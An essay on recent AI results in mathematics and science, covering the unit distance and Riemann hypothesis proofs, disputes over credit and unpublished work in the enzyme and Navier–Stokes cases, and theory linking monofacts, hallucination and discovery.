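Erdős used a square grid. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so in a large grid every point away from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65 steps. If the grid is shrunk so that √65 steps equal one unit, *n* points form about 8*n* pairs one unit apart, since each pair involves two points. Using 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, instead of 65 gives each point away from the edge 32 neighbours at the chosen distance. But larger numbers like this require larger grids, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs is below *n* raised to that exponent once *n*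 is large enough.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. For some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs at distance one. The construction extends Erdős's idea by replacing the grid with more elaborate number systems, in which many more steps have length one. A known theorem in algebraic number theory guarantees that there are infinitely many suitable systems.

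Number theorists already knew these tools. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* mentions the unit distance result and still concludes that, as of July 2026, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques. The surprise was that this theory applied to a problem about points in the plane. Most specialists had also believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to try to disprove it. Bloom regards this solution, along with those to problems 146 and 183, as "a watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research.

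The written proof is 18 pages long, but a later version in Lean is 1.2 million lines. The written proof can cite the theorem from number theory, while the Lean version has to derive it from first principles because nobody had added it to Lean's library. Most of those lines therefore repeat known mathematics, and the length of a formal proof doesn't show how much of it is new.

### One prompt and 4,000 problems

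In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress. It said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

OpenAI was more open about its next release, on 6 October, which contained 372 results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so about 9 percent of attempts led to a published result. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the results as full solutions, so about 6 percent of attempts fully solved the problem.

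Almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). This limits how much people could have steered the model, but even one prompt can contain a lot of help. A prompt that suggested looking for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture among exotic number systems would have supplied most of the discovery. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results, so outsiders can't rule out hints in the others.

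These results were also less certain to be correct than those in Epoch's test. Only 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Readers have to rely on specialists to check the results without a complete Lean proof, and specialists will be slowest to find mistakes where the method is unfamiliar.

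### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the most famous open problem in number theory. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, a formula closely connected with the primes, lie on a single line, apart from some easily described ones. If so, the number of primes up to any given size is always close to a simple estimate.

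On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable version. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks. The formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly, because experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Finally, several separately written programs checked every step of the proof.

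They used several programs to check the proof because any one might contain a bug, but the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean and its other checkers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. So the hypothesis is true, and anyone can rely on it without understanding the proof.

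A formal proof doesn't show that a written argument published alongside it is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written one. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it has no written version.

Without a written version, it is much harder to say what is new in the proof. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three results announced that day in order of how "digested" they were, with a human-readable proof about the equations of fluid flow first and Alpöge's proof last. At first glance, Alpöge's proof draws on large parts of modern number theory, including much of the Langlands programme, a wide network of conjectures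 and theorems linking number theory with other fields. It may still have a new idea at its centre, but it is 17 million lines long, so finding out may take years.

The human contribution is also hard to measure. Torres reports that Alpöge guided Claude over months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results needed one prompt. The code doesn't show whether Alpöge or Claude had each idea. Comparing their contributions would require the full record of their conversations, and even that might not show who had an idea that developed over a dozen exchanges.

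### Thirty-two of the top hundred

By December, djbinder (2026) had ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in a single year was four. The recent annual rate is 16 times that record.

djbinder's count and GPT-6 Astra's 3 percent on FrontierMath Erdős seem to conflict because they measure different things. Epoch tested one model, once per problem, with $300 to spend and a requirement to write the proof in Lean. djbinder counted anyone's results, including those of company staff with unreleased models and people who used AI heavily in their own work. That count shows how quickly mathematics is changing, but Epoch's score is a better guide to what one model is likely to do with one hard problem.

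### Grading autonomy and novelty

A tally like djbinder's counts Price's proof and Alpöge's equally, although one took a single model response and the other took months. The Google DeepMind team behind Aletheia has proposed two scales to separate such cases. The first grades autonomy as primarily human, a collaboration between humans and AI, or essentially autonomous. The second grades significance as negligible novelty (0), minor novelty (1), publishable research (2), major advance (3) or landmark breakthrough (4). On these scales, the Riemann proof would be a collaboration at level 4. GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture would be essentially autonomous, at level 2 or 3.

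Another scale measures what the AI contributed. The top level is for results where the model produced the central argument or object, the middle for those where it supplied essential steps in a proof that people led, and the bottom for those where it helped with tools or checking. A result can rank high on this scale and low on autonomy, because a model may find the central argument only after a mathematician has spent weeks steering it away from dead ends.

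A note on each paper may be more useful than any grade. Claude (2026), an August paper about zeros of the zeta function, lists an AI model as its sole author. Its credit note attributes the argument to the model and names the person who posed the problem and guided the work, two others who independently rederived the argument, and the person who organised the Lean version.

None of these scales rates the novelty of a method separately. The significance scale comes closest, but it combines the importance of a theorem with the originality of its proof. A landmark theorem could follow from known techniques, and a method that people use for decades could first appear in the proof of a minor one. Experts can judge a method only once they understand the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom expect it to take some time to understand the proof of problem 571, which Bloom considers the most difficult of GPT-6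 Astra's five.

### Old tools or new ideas

One interpretation of these proofs is that AI systems recombine what they have read. The unit distance proof, the random walk and the double counting all fit this description. So does an example from the mathematician Roman Sauer, who is quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favourite trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. OpenAI's October release used that trick, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart.

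In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that recent models tended to reuse existing ideas on tasks from its own research, where there was no proof checker. The models also relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These problems resemble the weakness in evaluation that Sutton described, though research about AI differs from proving theorems.

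The other reading is that the proofs contain new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) sees "clever new ideas" in the October papers and expects mathematicians to use them in many ways once they understand them. Sauer, who recognised the trick, still called the two solutions "deeply creative".

Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21 percent, in OpenAI's October release. If AI were mainly good at searching, we would expect most of its successes to be counterexamples, since a search can sometimes find one without much theory. The low shares rule out that explanation, but they don't show that the proofs are original.

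Much of the disagreement is about what counts as original. If an original proof has to avoid known techniques, hardly any human proof would qualify either. Sauer repeats an old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods. Nobody seems to have judged human and AI proofs by the same test, but First Proof would be a good place to start. Its contributors have already solved every problem, so the organisers could mix those human proofs with the AI submissions and ask the referees to grade them all for novelty. They would probably have to rewrite all the proofs in one style first, so that the referees couldn't recognise the AI proofs by their prose.

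A fair test would also have to include work other than solving problems. Epoch AI thinks it would be a significant further step to develop new theory from scratch to solve a problem, and as of July it knew of no AI result that involved this. The Riemann proof may turn out to be the first, once people can read it. In all three tests, people had already chosen the questions, but the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, often finds it harder to discover the right lemma to prove than to prove it.

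## Anthropic's enzyme system and the Navier–Stokes proof: disputes over unpublished work

The mathematicians behind First Proof had solved their problems and said so before any model tried them, so nobody mistook the models' answers for the first ones. Scientists more often keep unfinished work to themselves for months or years, and a literature search can't find it. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a discovery that overlapped with outside scientists' unpublished work. In both cases, the scientists had put some of that work into the company's products.

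### A repeating pattern in the DNA of viruses

Anthropic formed a biology research group in spring 2026 and announced the group's first result on 23 September. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists.

In a single research brief, they asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports from the preprint that agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the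 enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

An agent made the discovery during a side investigation, while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual reverse transcriptase. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, it counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar. The DNA came from bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists already knew the enzyme, but Anthropic said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and a partner gene beside them. The company named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

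The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. CRISPR also has a row of repeats, which holds the guide sequences that direct an enzyme to its target. Anthropic's scientists found that the ART repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats probably have a function. The team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs.

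### What Mestre did and didn't allege

A few days later, the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre objected that a team at the University of Copenhagen had already found the pattern. The CNN report *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him as calling it "essentially the same finding". In a second article on AI and science, 张 reports that Mestre and colleagues had studied related enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished material with Claude while using it for research. *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) reports that Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account.

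Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and had no evidence that the unpublished material influenced Claude's result. Mestre thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests, which could be true even if none of the Copenhagen files reached the model.

Anthropic replied that it hadn't known of any research describing the same finding, and that Claude's particular contribution was recognising that the enzymes belong to a larger system. It also said that Claude is not trained on user transcripts. The company's biology team can't access them either, according to the New York Times report that appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

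The statement about training is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5, which says the company may train on chats if the user allows it. Both could be true if, for example, the denial covers only the model that ran the search. But Mestre's privacy settings and the date each draft went into Claude would then matter.

### Whether it counts as a discovery

Critics object that other people already knew of the pattern, that people guided the search, and that a pattern with no known function isn't yet a discovery. Answering each objection requires different evidence.

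If Mestre's drafts contain the same pattern, ART was not new to humanity. It could still have been new to the model, which would make it a rediscovery. Outsiders can't compare the two findings until the Copenhagen work is public. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of copying, because the repeats are in the DNA itself, and two people who independently look at the same stretch will see the same pattern.

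Nobody intervened during the 21.5 hours, but people chose the family of enzymes and wrote the brief beforehand, and read the 19 reports afterwards. Anthropic also says that one team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory, so some expert knowledge may have entered through training instead of the brief. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because the agent took a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data. It would help to know how many other briefs the team had tried, because someone who tries fifty and keeps the one that works has done part of the search.

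The objection about function is the strongest one against calling the finding a "discovery". One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), the Japanese edition of an article on when AI can be said to discover something. Anthropic's comparison with CRISPR both supports and weakens its claim. CRISPR also started as a set of unexplained repeats, which biologists first reported in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. Noticing the repeats was a real contribution, but most of the work came later. The same objection would apply to Mestre's finding unless the drafts explain what the system does.

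### Navier–Stokes in September

The mathematical dispute began two weeks earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. The official problem has four versions, two of which allow a smooth outside force on the fluid. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), and mathematicians see a blow-up there as a step towards solving the full problem.

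Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on such blow-ups for almost a year. They were extending Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method, which uses an outside force. Willison (2026) writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they relied heavily on Claude and on OpenAI's Codex.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge have their breakthrough |
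| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that someone has solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and sets its agents to work on those still open |
| 5 September | The agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and offers Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint announcement |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish a blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force |
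| 8 September | OpenAI announces its Navier–Stokes proof |

OpenAI used an unreleased model and roughly 10,000 agents. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the agents first made progress on an easier Euler problem, and OpenAI then gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest until its speed grows without limit, although its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

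### Two denials, a day apart

Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. The company replied that the model hadn't looked up user data. Buckmaster says the company did not answer a second question, specifically about training. He wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

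In its announcement on 8 September, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The next evening, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

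The second statement goes back two months from 9 September, to 9 July, so it covers the breakthrough in August but not the earlier months of the project. It mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's. The first statement still applies to everything else. De-identifying a draft removes the mathematician's name but leaves the argument intact.

Whether OpenAI could have trained on the drafts depends on the type of account used. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI doesn't train on what enterprise customers enter by default, but users of personal accounts have to opt out. The model's training cutoff doesn't help much either, because the model was still in training and OpenAI brought in newer versions during the 88 hours, so there is no single cutoff to compare with the dates of the drafts.

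No evidence shows that the drafts influenced the proof. The most valuable drafts were only weeks old when the agents started, so it seems unlikely that the model was trained on them. The early drafts could still have revealed the general approach.

### Similar methods and the value of a rumour

Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof used an outside force, and hardly anyone else seemed to be trying that. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But the article adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the approaches "appear to be different".

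A shared general method is weak evidence of copying in this case. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public, the official problem allows an outside force, and the agents had access to stored web pages, so both groups could have started from the same papers. Shared details that the proof didn't require, such as odd notation, an unnecessary step or a mistake, would be stronger evidence. Specialists can look for these now that both groups' papers are public.

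OpenAI says a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work prompted its whole effort, so it did gain something from them. Suppose one serious attempt at a famous problem costs $5 million. If the company thinks each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, it should expect to spend $500 million per solution and will probably not bother. If a rumour that someone has solved the problem with a language model raises the estimate to 25 percent, the expected cost falls to $20 million. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to set agents to find it.

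OpenAI's decision to try the problem was therefore not independent of Buckmaster and Alpöge, even if every line of the proof was. This has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, but it matters when judging what AI can do alone, because choosing a problem that is ready to be solved is part of research.

### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

An earlier case is easier to judge because the likely source was public. In early 2025 Google tested its AI co-scientist, a system of agents that proposes hypotheses, on a question that José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had answered in unpublished work. The group studies pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside virus-like particles, and the question was how the same pieces end up in many different species. A particle's tail determines which bacteria it can enter, and the group had found that the particles pick up tails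 from viruses that infect different species.

The co-scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days, whereas the group had spent years on the problem. The BBC reported that Penadés was so surprised he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't.

However, the group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and New Scientist reported that the system had this paper to work from. The paper supplied a key step. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from viruses of other species. The researchers had missed this because they thought a particle could take a tail only from a virus infecting the same cell. The system may have succeeded partly because it did not account for that apparent limit.

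In an article that forum user brianpeiris reposted, Penadés says that everything "was already published, but in different bits", and that the system put it together. His group already knew the answer, so it was not new to humanity, and its main ingredient was not new to the model. The system also offered four other hypotheses. Penadés said that they all made sense, and that one had never occurred to his group, which then began to investigate it. That hypothesis is a better candidate for a new idea than the one that made the news.

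### Who holds the evidence

Disputes like these are hard to settle because most of the evidence belongs to the company whose claim is in question.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the scientists have the result first? | Dated notebooks, drafts and file histories | The scientists |
| Could their conversations have been used for training? | Account settings and retention logs, which record what the company kept and for how long | The company, though users can see their own settings |
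| Did the material enter the training corpus? | Training records that list the sources and dates of the data | The company |
| Did the agents look it up? | Full logs of what the agents read and wrote | The company |
| How much did people steer the work? | Every prompt, including those for failed attempts | The company |

A dated notebook can show that a scientist had a result first, but not that a model copied it. Scientists can also prove the date without revealing the result by publicly posting a *hash* of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. They can release the file later to show that it existed when they posted the hash. Robert Hooke did much the same in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and gave the solution two years later.

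An independent auditor could answer most of the other questions without making anyone's secrets public. Given the scientists' drafts and the company's training data, the auditor could search the data for passages with the same meaning as the drafts, as Davydov and colleagues did for SmolLM. The search would have to include synthetic data, since another model might have restated a draft. Finding no match would mean little if the company had already deleted the relevant data. Deleting old conversations protects users' privacy but may also destroy the only evidence that could settle a dispute.

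Anthropic could test the enzyme case more directly by giving the same brief and database to another company's model with a training cutoff before the September announcement and no web access. The original search used 215.6 million tokens, about a six-hundredth of what OpenAI's agents wrote while solving Navier–Stokes, so repeating it should take fairly little compute. If the other model also found ART, public data would evidently be enough, and we wouldn't need to suppose that Claude had learned of it from Mestre. If it didn't find ART, the reason might simply be that it was a weaker model.

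Better records would help show how much humans guided the model. The essay *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* (2026) calls for researchers to record important choices, rejected alternatives and human overrides as they happen. Such a record is more convincing than an account a company writes after someone challenges its claim.

### What scientists now keep to themselves

On 16 September, a week before the enzyme announcement, *Nature* published an editorial about credit. According to 张, it urged AI companies to work with scientists on a reliable and transparent way to recognise contributions. It also asked for independent verification, more openness about how the research was done, and proper acknowledgement of earlier work. These requests fit the Navier–Stokes case well because the companies hold most of the records.

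Some scientists now limit what they share with AI models. 张 reports that Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors. She first replaces the names of variables and parameters with generic labels, which hide what the experiment measures but not how the analysis works. Samuel Mehr, a cognitive scientist at the University of Auckland, forbids students to upload protected information to commercial models and advises them not to use the models for any part of their research.

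However, scientists can't control every way their unpublished ideas might reach a language model. A reviewer might paste a confidential grant application into a chatbot, although the Wellcome Trust and some other funders have banned this. David Krueger, founder of the nonprofit Evitable, warns that opting out of training, or not using the systems at all, may not keep an idea safe.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Resolution, thinks that models will keep reaching answers before scientists do, even without access to private data, because published work gives them enough to build on. If Irving is right, secrecy won't prevent scientists from being overtaken. It will also make novelty harder to judge, since a model can rediscover an unpublished result without anyone being able to tell. A scientist worried about credit may be safer publishing a preliminary result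 early.

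## Materials and DNA experiments: why discoveries and false statements arise together

The disputes over the enzyme system and the Navier–Stokes proof are hard to settle because outsiders can't see what the models trained on. Researchers who choose the training examples avoid part of this problem. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on data sets they had built, then counted how often the models gave correct chemical formulas and DNA edits that weren't in those data sets. They call each success a discovery, but these were rediscoveries, because scientists already knew all the answers.

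The models made more discoveries when more of their training examples appeared only once in the data. Earlier research had linked the share of such examples to hallucination. Both results depend on a statistical method older than language models.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a birdwatcher has listed 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species that appear only once on the list. *Good–Turing estimation* gives a 12 in 100 chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

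The method works because a bird crossed out at random can stand in for the next arrival. Its species is missing from the other 99 entries only if it appeared once on the full list, which is true of 12 of the 100 birds. This holds for any mixture of common and rare species, and for a list of *n* birds the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. But the method doesn't show how many species are missing, or which ones. The missing species, which make up about 12 percent of arrivals, could be a few fairly common ones or thousands of very rare ones.

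For a language model, the training corpus corresponds to the list, and facts correspond to the species. A *monofact* is a fact that appears exactly once in the corpus. The *monofact rate* is the number of monofacts divided by the total number of statements, counting repeats. If 200 of a corpus's 1,000 statements are monofacts, the rate is 0.2, and about one in five further statements from the same source would be new to the model.

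### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to set a lower limit on hallucination. They define calibration for models that write text. All possible statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them, and the model is calibrated if its total probability for each group matches how often statements from that group appear in the source of the training data. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model predicts text better when its probabilities match real frequencies.

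With a monofact rate of 0.2, a calibrated model has to give unseen statements a total probability of about 0.2, but it has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones. If the corpus doesn't mention somebody's birthday, the model can only spread probability over all 365 dates, and 364 of them are wrong. Nearly all of the 0.2 therefore goes to false statements.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99 percent probability:

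hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. With a million documents and 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are 0.003 and 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model with a monofact rate of 0.2 would then state falsehoods at least 19 percent of the time. Kalai and Vempala also show that some calibrated models state falsehoods no more often than the monofact rate, so no proof could raise this lower limit by much.

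The proof assumes a simplified world in which each document contains at most one fact, everything in the corpus is true, and the documents are independent samples from a source that never changes. False statements vastly outnumber true ones. The most important assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

That is reasonable for *arbitrary* facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, but wrong for *systematic* facts, which follow from rules a model can learn. There is no statistical reason for a model to get 48,317 × 62,904 wrong, for example. The bound also doesn't explain why models became notorious for inventing references. Most books and articles appear in a corpus more than once, so Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

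*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from the claim about how often it does. Both claims require the monofact rate to exceed the error terms. Under a weaker version of the equal-likelihood assumption, the error grows with the corpus, so the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the corpus is large enough. This doesn't show that a larger corpus would prevent hallucination.

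The theorem also does not apply to every system that answers questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of answered questions and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It avoids errors by giving up calibration. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining, and that later training can reduce it. They also extend the theorem's bound to models that receive prompts and can decline to answer. For example, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts.

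Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with simple models that choose each item based on the one before it. They trained the models on facts about films. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The hallucination rate stayed below the monofact rate because calibration worsened at the same time, which the bound allows.

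They also found that when they repeated 5 percent of the training examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning, one small model made about 40 percent fewer false statements and recalled facts about as accurately as before. Repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so it produced fewer low-confidence statements. If discoveries also come from low-confidence statements, repetition could reduce them too.

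### The frontier

Taken literally, Kalai and Vempala's assumptions make discovery almost impossible. If falsehoods outnumber facts by 100,000 to one and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, any new statement has at most about one chance in 100,000 of being true. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore drop the equal-likelihood assumption for a set of plausible statements, which they call the *frontier*.

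A statement is on the frontier if it isn't in the training data but has a moderate chance, between α and β, of being true given that data. For example, a chemist who knows a compound of sodium and a matching compound of potassium might guess that rubidium forms one too. This guess is far more likely to be right than a random formula. Almost all unseen statements beyond the frontier are false.

Two further quantities determine how much a model can be expected to discover. One is the monofact rate μ, which estimates how much probability the model gives to unseen statements. The other is ρ, the share of that probability that the model wastes on statements beyond the frontier. Ignoring calibration error and sampling error, the expected share of discoveries in the model's output satisfies

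α × (1 − ρ) × μ ≤ discovery ≤ β × μ

Suppose the monofact rate is 0.2, frontier statements have a 0.1 to 0.4 chance of being true, and the model wastes half of the probability it gives to unseen statements. The lower limit on the discovery rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 and the upper limit is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so between 10 and 80 of every 1,000 statements should be discoveries.

The same probabilities determine the ratio of discoveries to false statements on the frontier. If each statement has a 0.1 chance of being true, the model makes one true statement for every nine false ones. If the chance is 0.4, it makes two true statements for every three false ones. A model can't make only the discoveries, because the training data don't contain enough information to distinguish them from the false statements.

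These ratios leave out the statements beyond the frontier. If the model gives unseen statements a total probability of exactly 0.2 and puts half of it beyond the frontier, only 0.1 is left for the frontier. Discoveries then make up between 0.01 and 0.04 of its output, and nearly all the other unseen statements are false, so the overall ratio of discoveries to false statements is between 1 to 19 and 1 to 4. The theorem's upper limit of 0.08 is higher because it doesn't account for the probability placed beyond the frontier.

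Nobody knows α or β for a real science. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard to estimate, which makes it hard to calculate numerical bounds. A laboratory could estimate them by testing a random sample of plausible candidates, but it would then be running the experiments that the estimates were meant to help it plan.

The bounds also require that the model never places a frontier statement in the same probability group as a statement it has seen. This seems doubtful for monofacts, which are facts the model has seen only once, because it may well give them about the same probability as a good guess. Miao and Kearns describe monofacts and plausible falsehoods as statistically indistinguishable where a model is uncertain.

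### Recovering new materials and DNA edits

The first experiment used the Materials Project, a public database of materials and their properties. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, which have knowledge cutoffs in June and August 2024. The training examples came from the database's snapshot of 14 November 2024, and the test formulas first appeared in the snapshot of 25 September 2025.

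Each prompt listed the elements in a material, some of its properties, and the positions of its atoms with their identities removed. The model had to give the exact formula. In one example, the prompt listed iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony, along with 36 atomic positions. The answer was MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆, which has 36 atoms.

The researchers built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. At each rate, they fine-tuned the models on 10,000 examples, using three separately drawn sets. They then trained the models on another 4,000 examples that included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. They gave Claude each answer and told it to write as if it were working the answer out.

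The second experiment used DNA. Each prompt contained a 200-base sequence and how much one edit had changed its regulatory activity (how strongly it switches a gene on) in three human cell lines. The model had to find the edit, including its exact position and the new bases. The first training stage used 20,000 examples and the second used 4,000. The data set came out in October 2024, after both models' cutoffs, so the researchers held back test examples at random instead of splitting them by date.

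Discovery rose with the monofact rate in both fields and for both models, whether the researchers counted one attempt per problem or 16. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b recovered a 2025 material at least once in 16 attempts.

| Monofact rate | With atomic positions | Without atomic positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 1.0 | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The gain of 6.5 percentage points in the middle column is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gain came at monofact rates above 0.5.

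The model still recovered more than a fifth of the materials when the monofact rate was zero. At that rate, the theory's upper limit consists only of error terms, so monofacts in the fine-tuning data can't explain most of these discoveries. The most likely other source is pretraining, which taught the models a lot of chemistry, but the monofact rate of that data is unknown. The table also counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, whereas the theory is about the share of all output. The experiments therefore test whether more monofacts lead to more discoveries, but they don't test the theory's numerical bounds.

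"Monofact" also has a looser meaning in the experiments than in the theory. For materials, a monofact is a set of elements that appears only once in the training set. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so a training set consisting of one example of each would contain no monofacts, although each formula appears only once. For DNA, a monofact is a sequence that shares no more than 150 bases with any other training example.

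The atomic positions are a large hint, because they come from the material the model has to identify. A chemist looking for an unknown compound wouldn't have them. Removing them lowered the scores but left the gain from monofacts almost unchanged, at 6.7 points. The DNA task may contain a hint too. In the paper's example, the edit is at position 100, the middle of the sequence. If most edits in the data set are there, a model could learn the position and would often have only three bases to choose from. That would make the task much easier, though it wouldn't explain why scores rise with the monofact rate.

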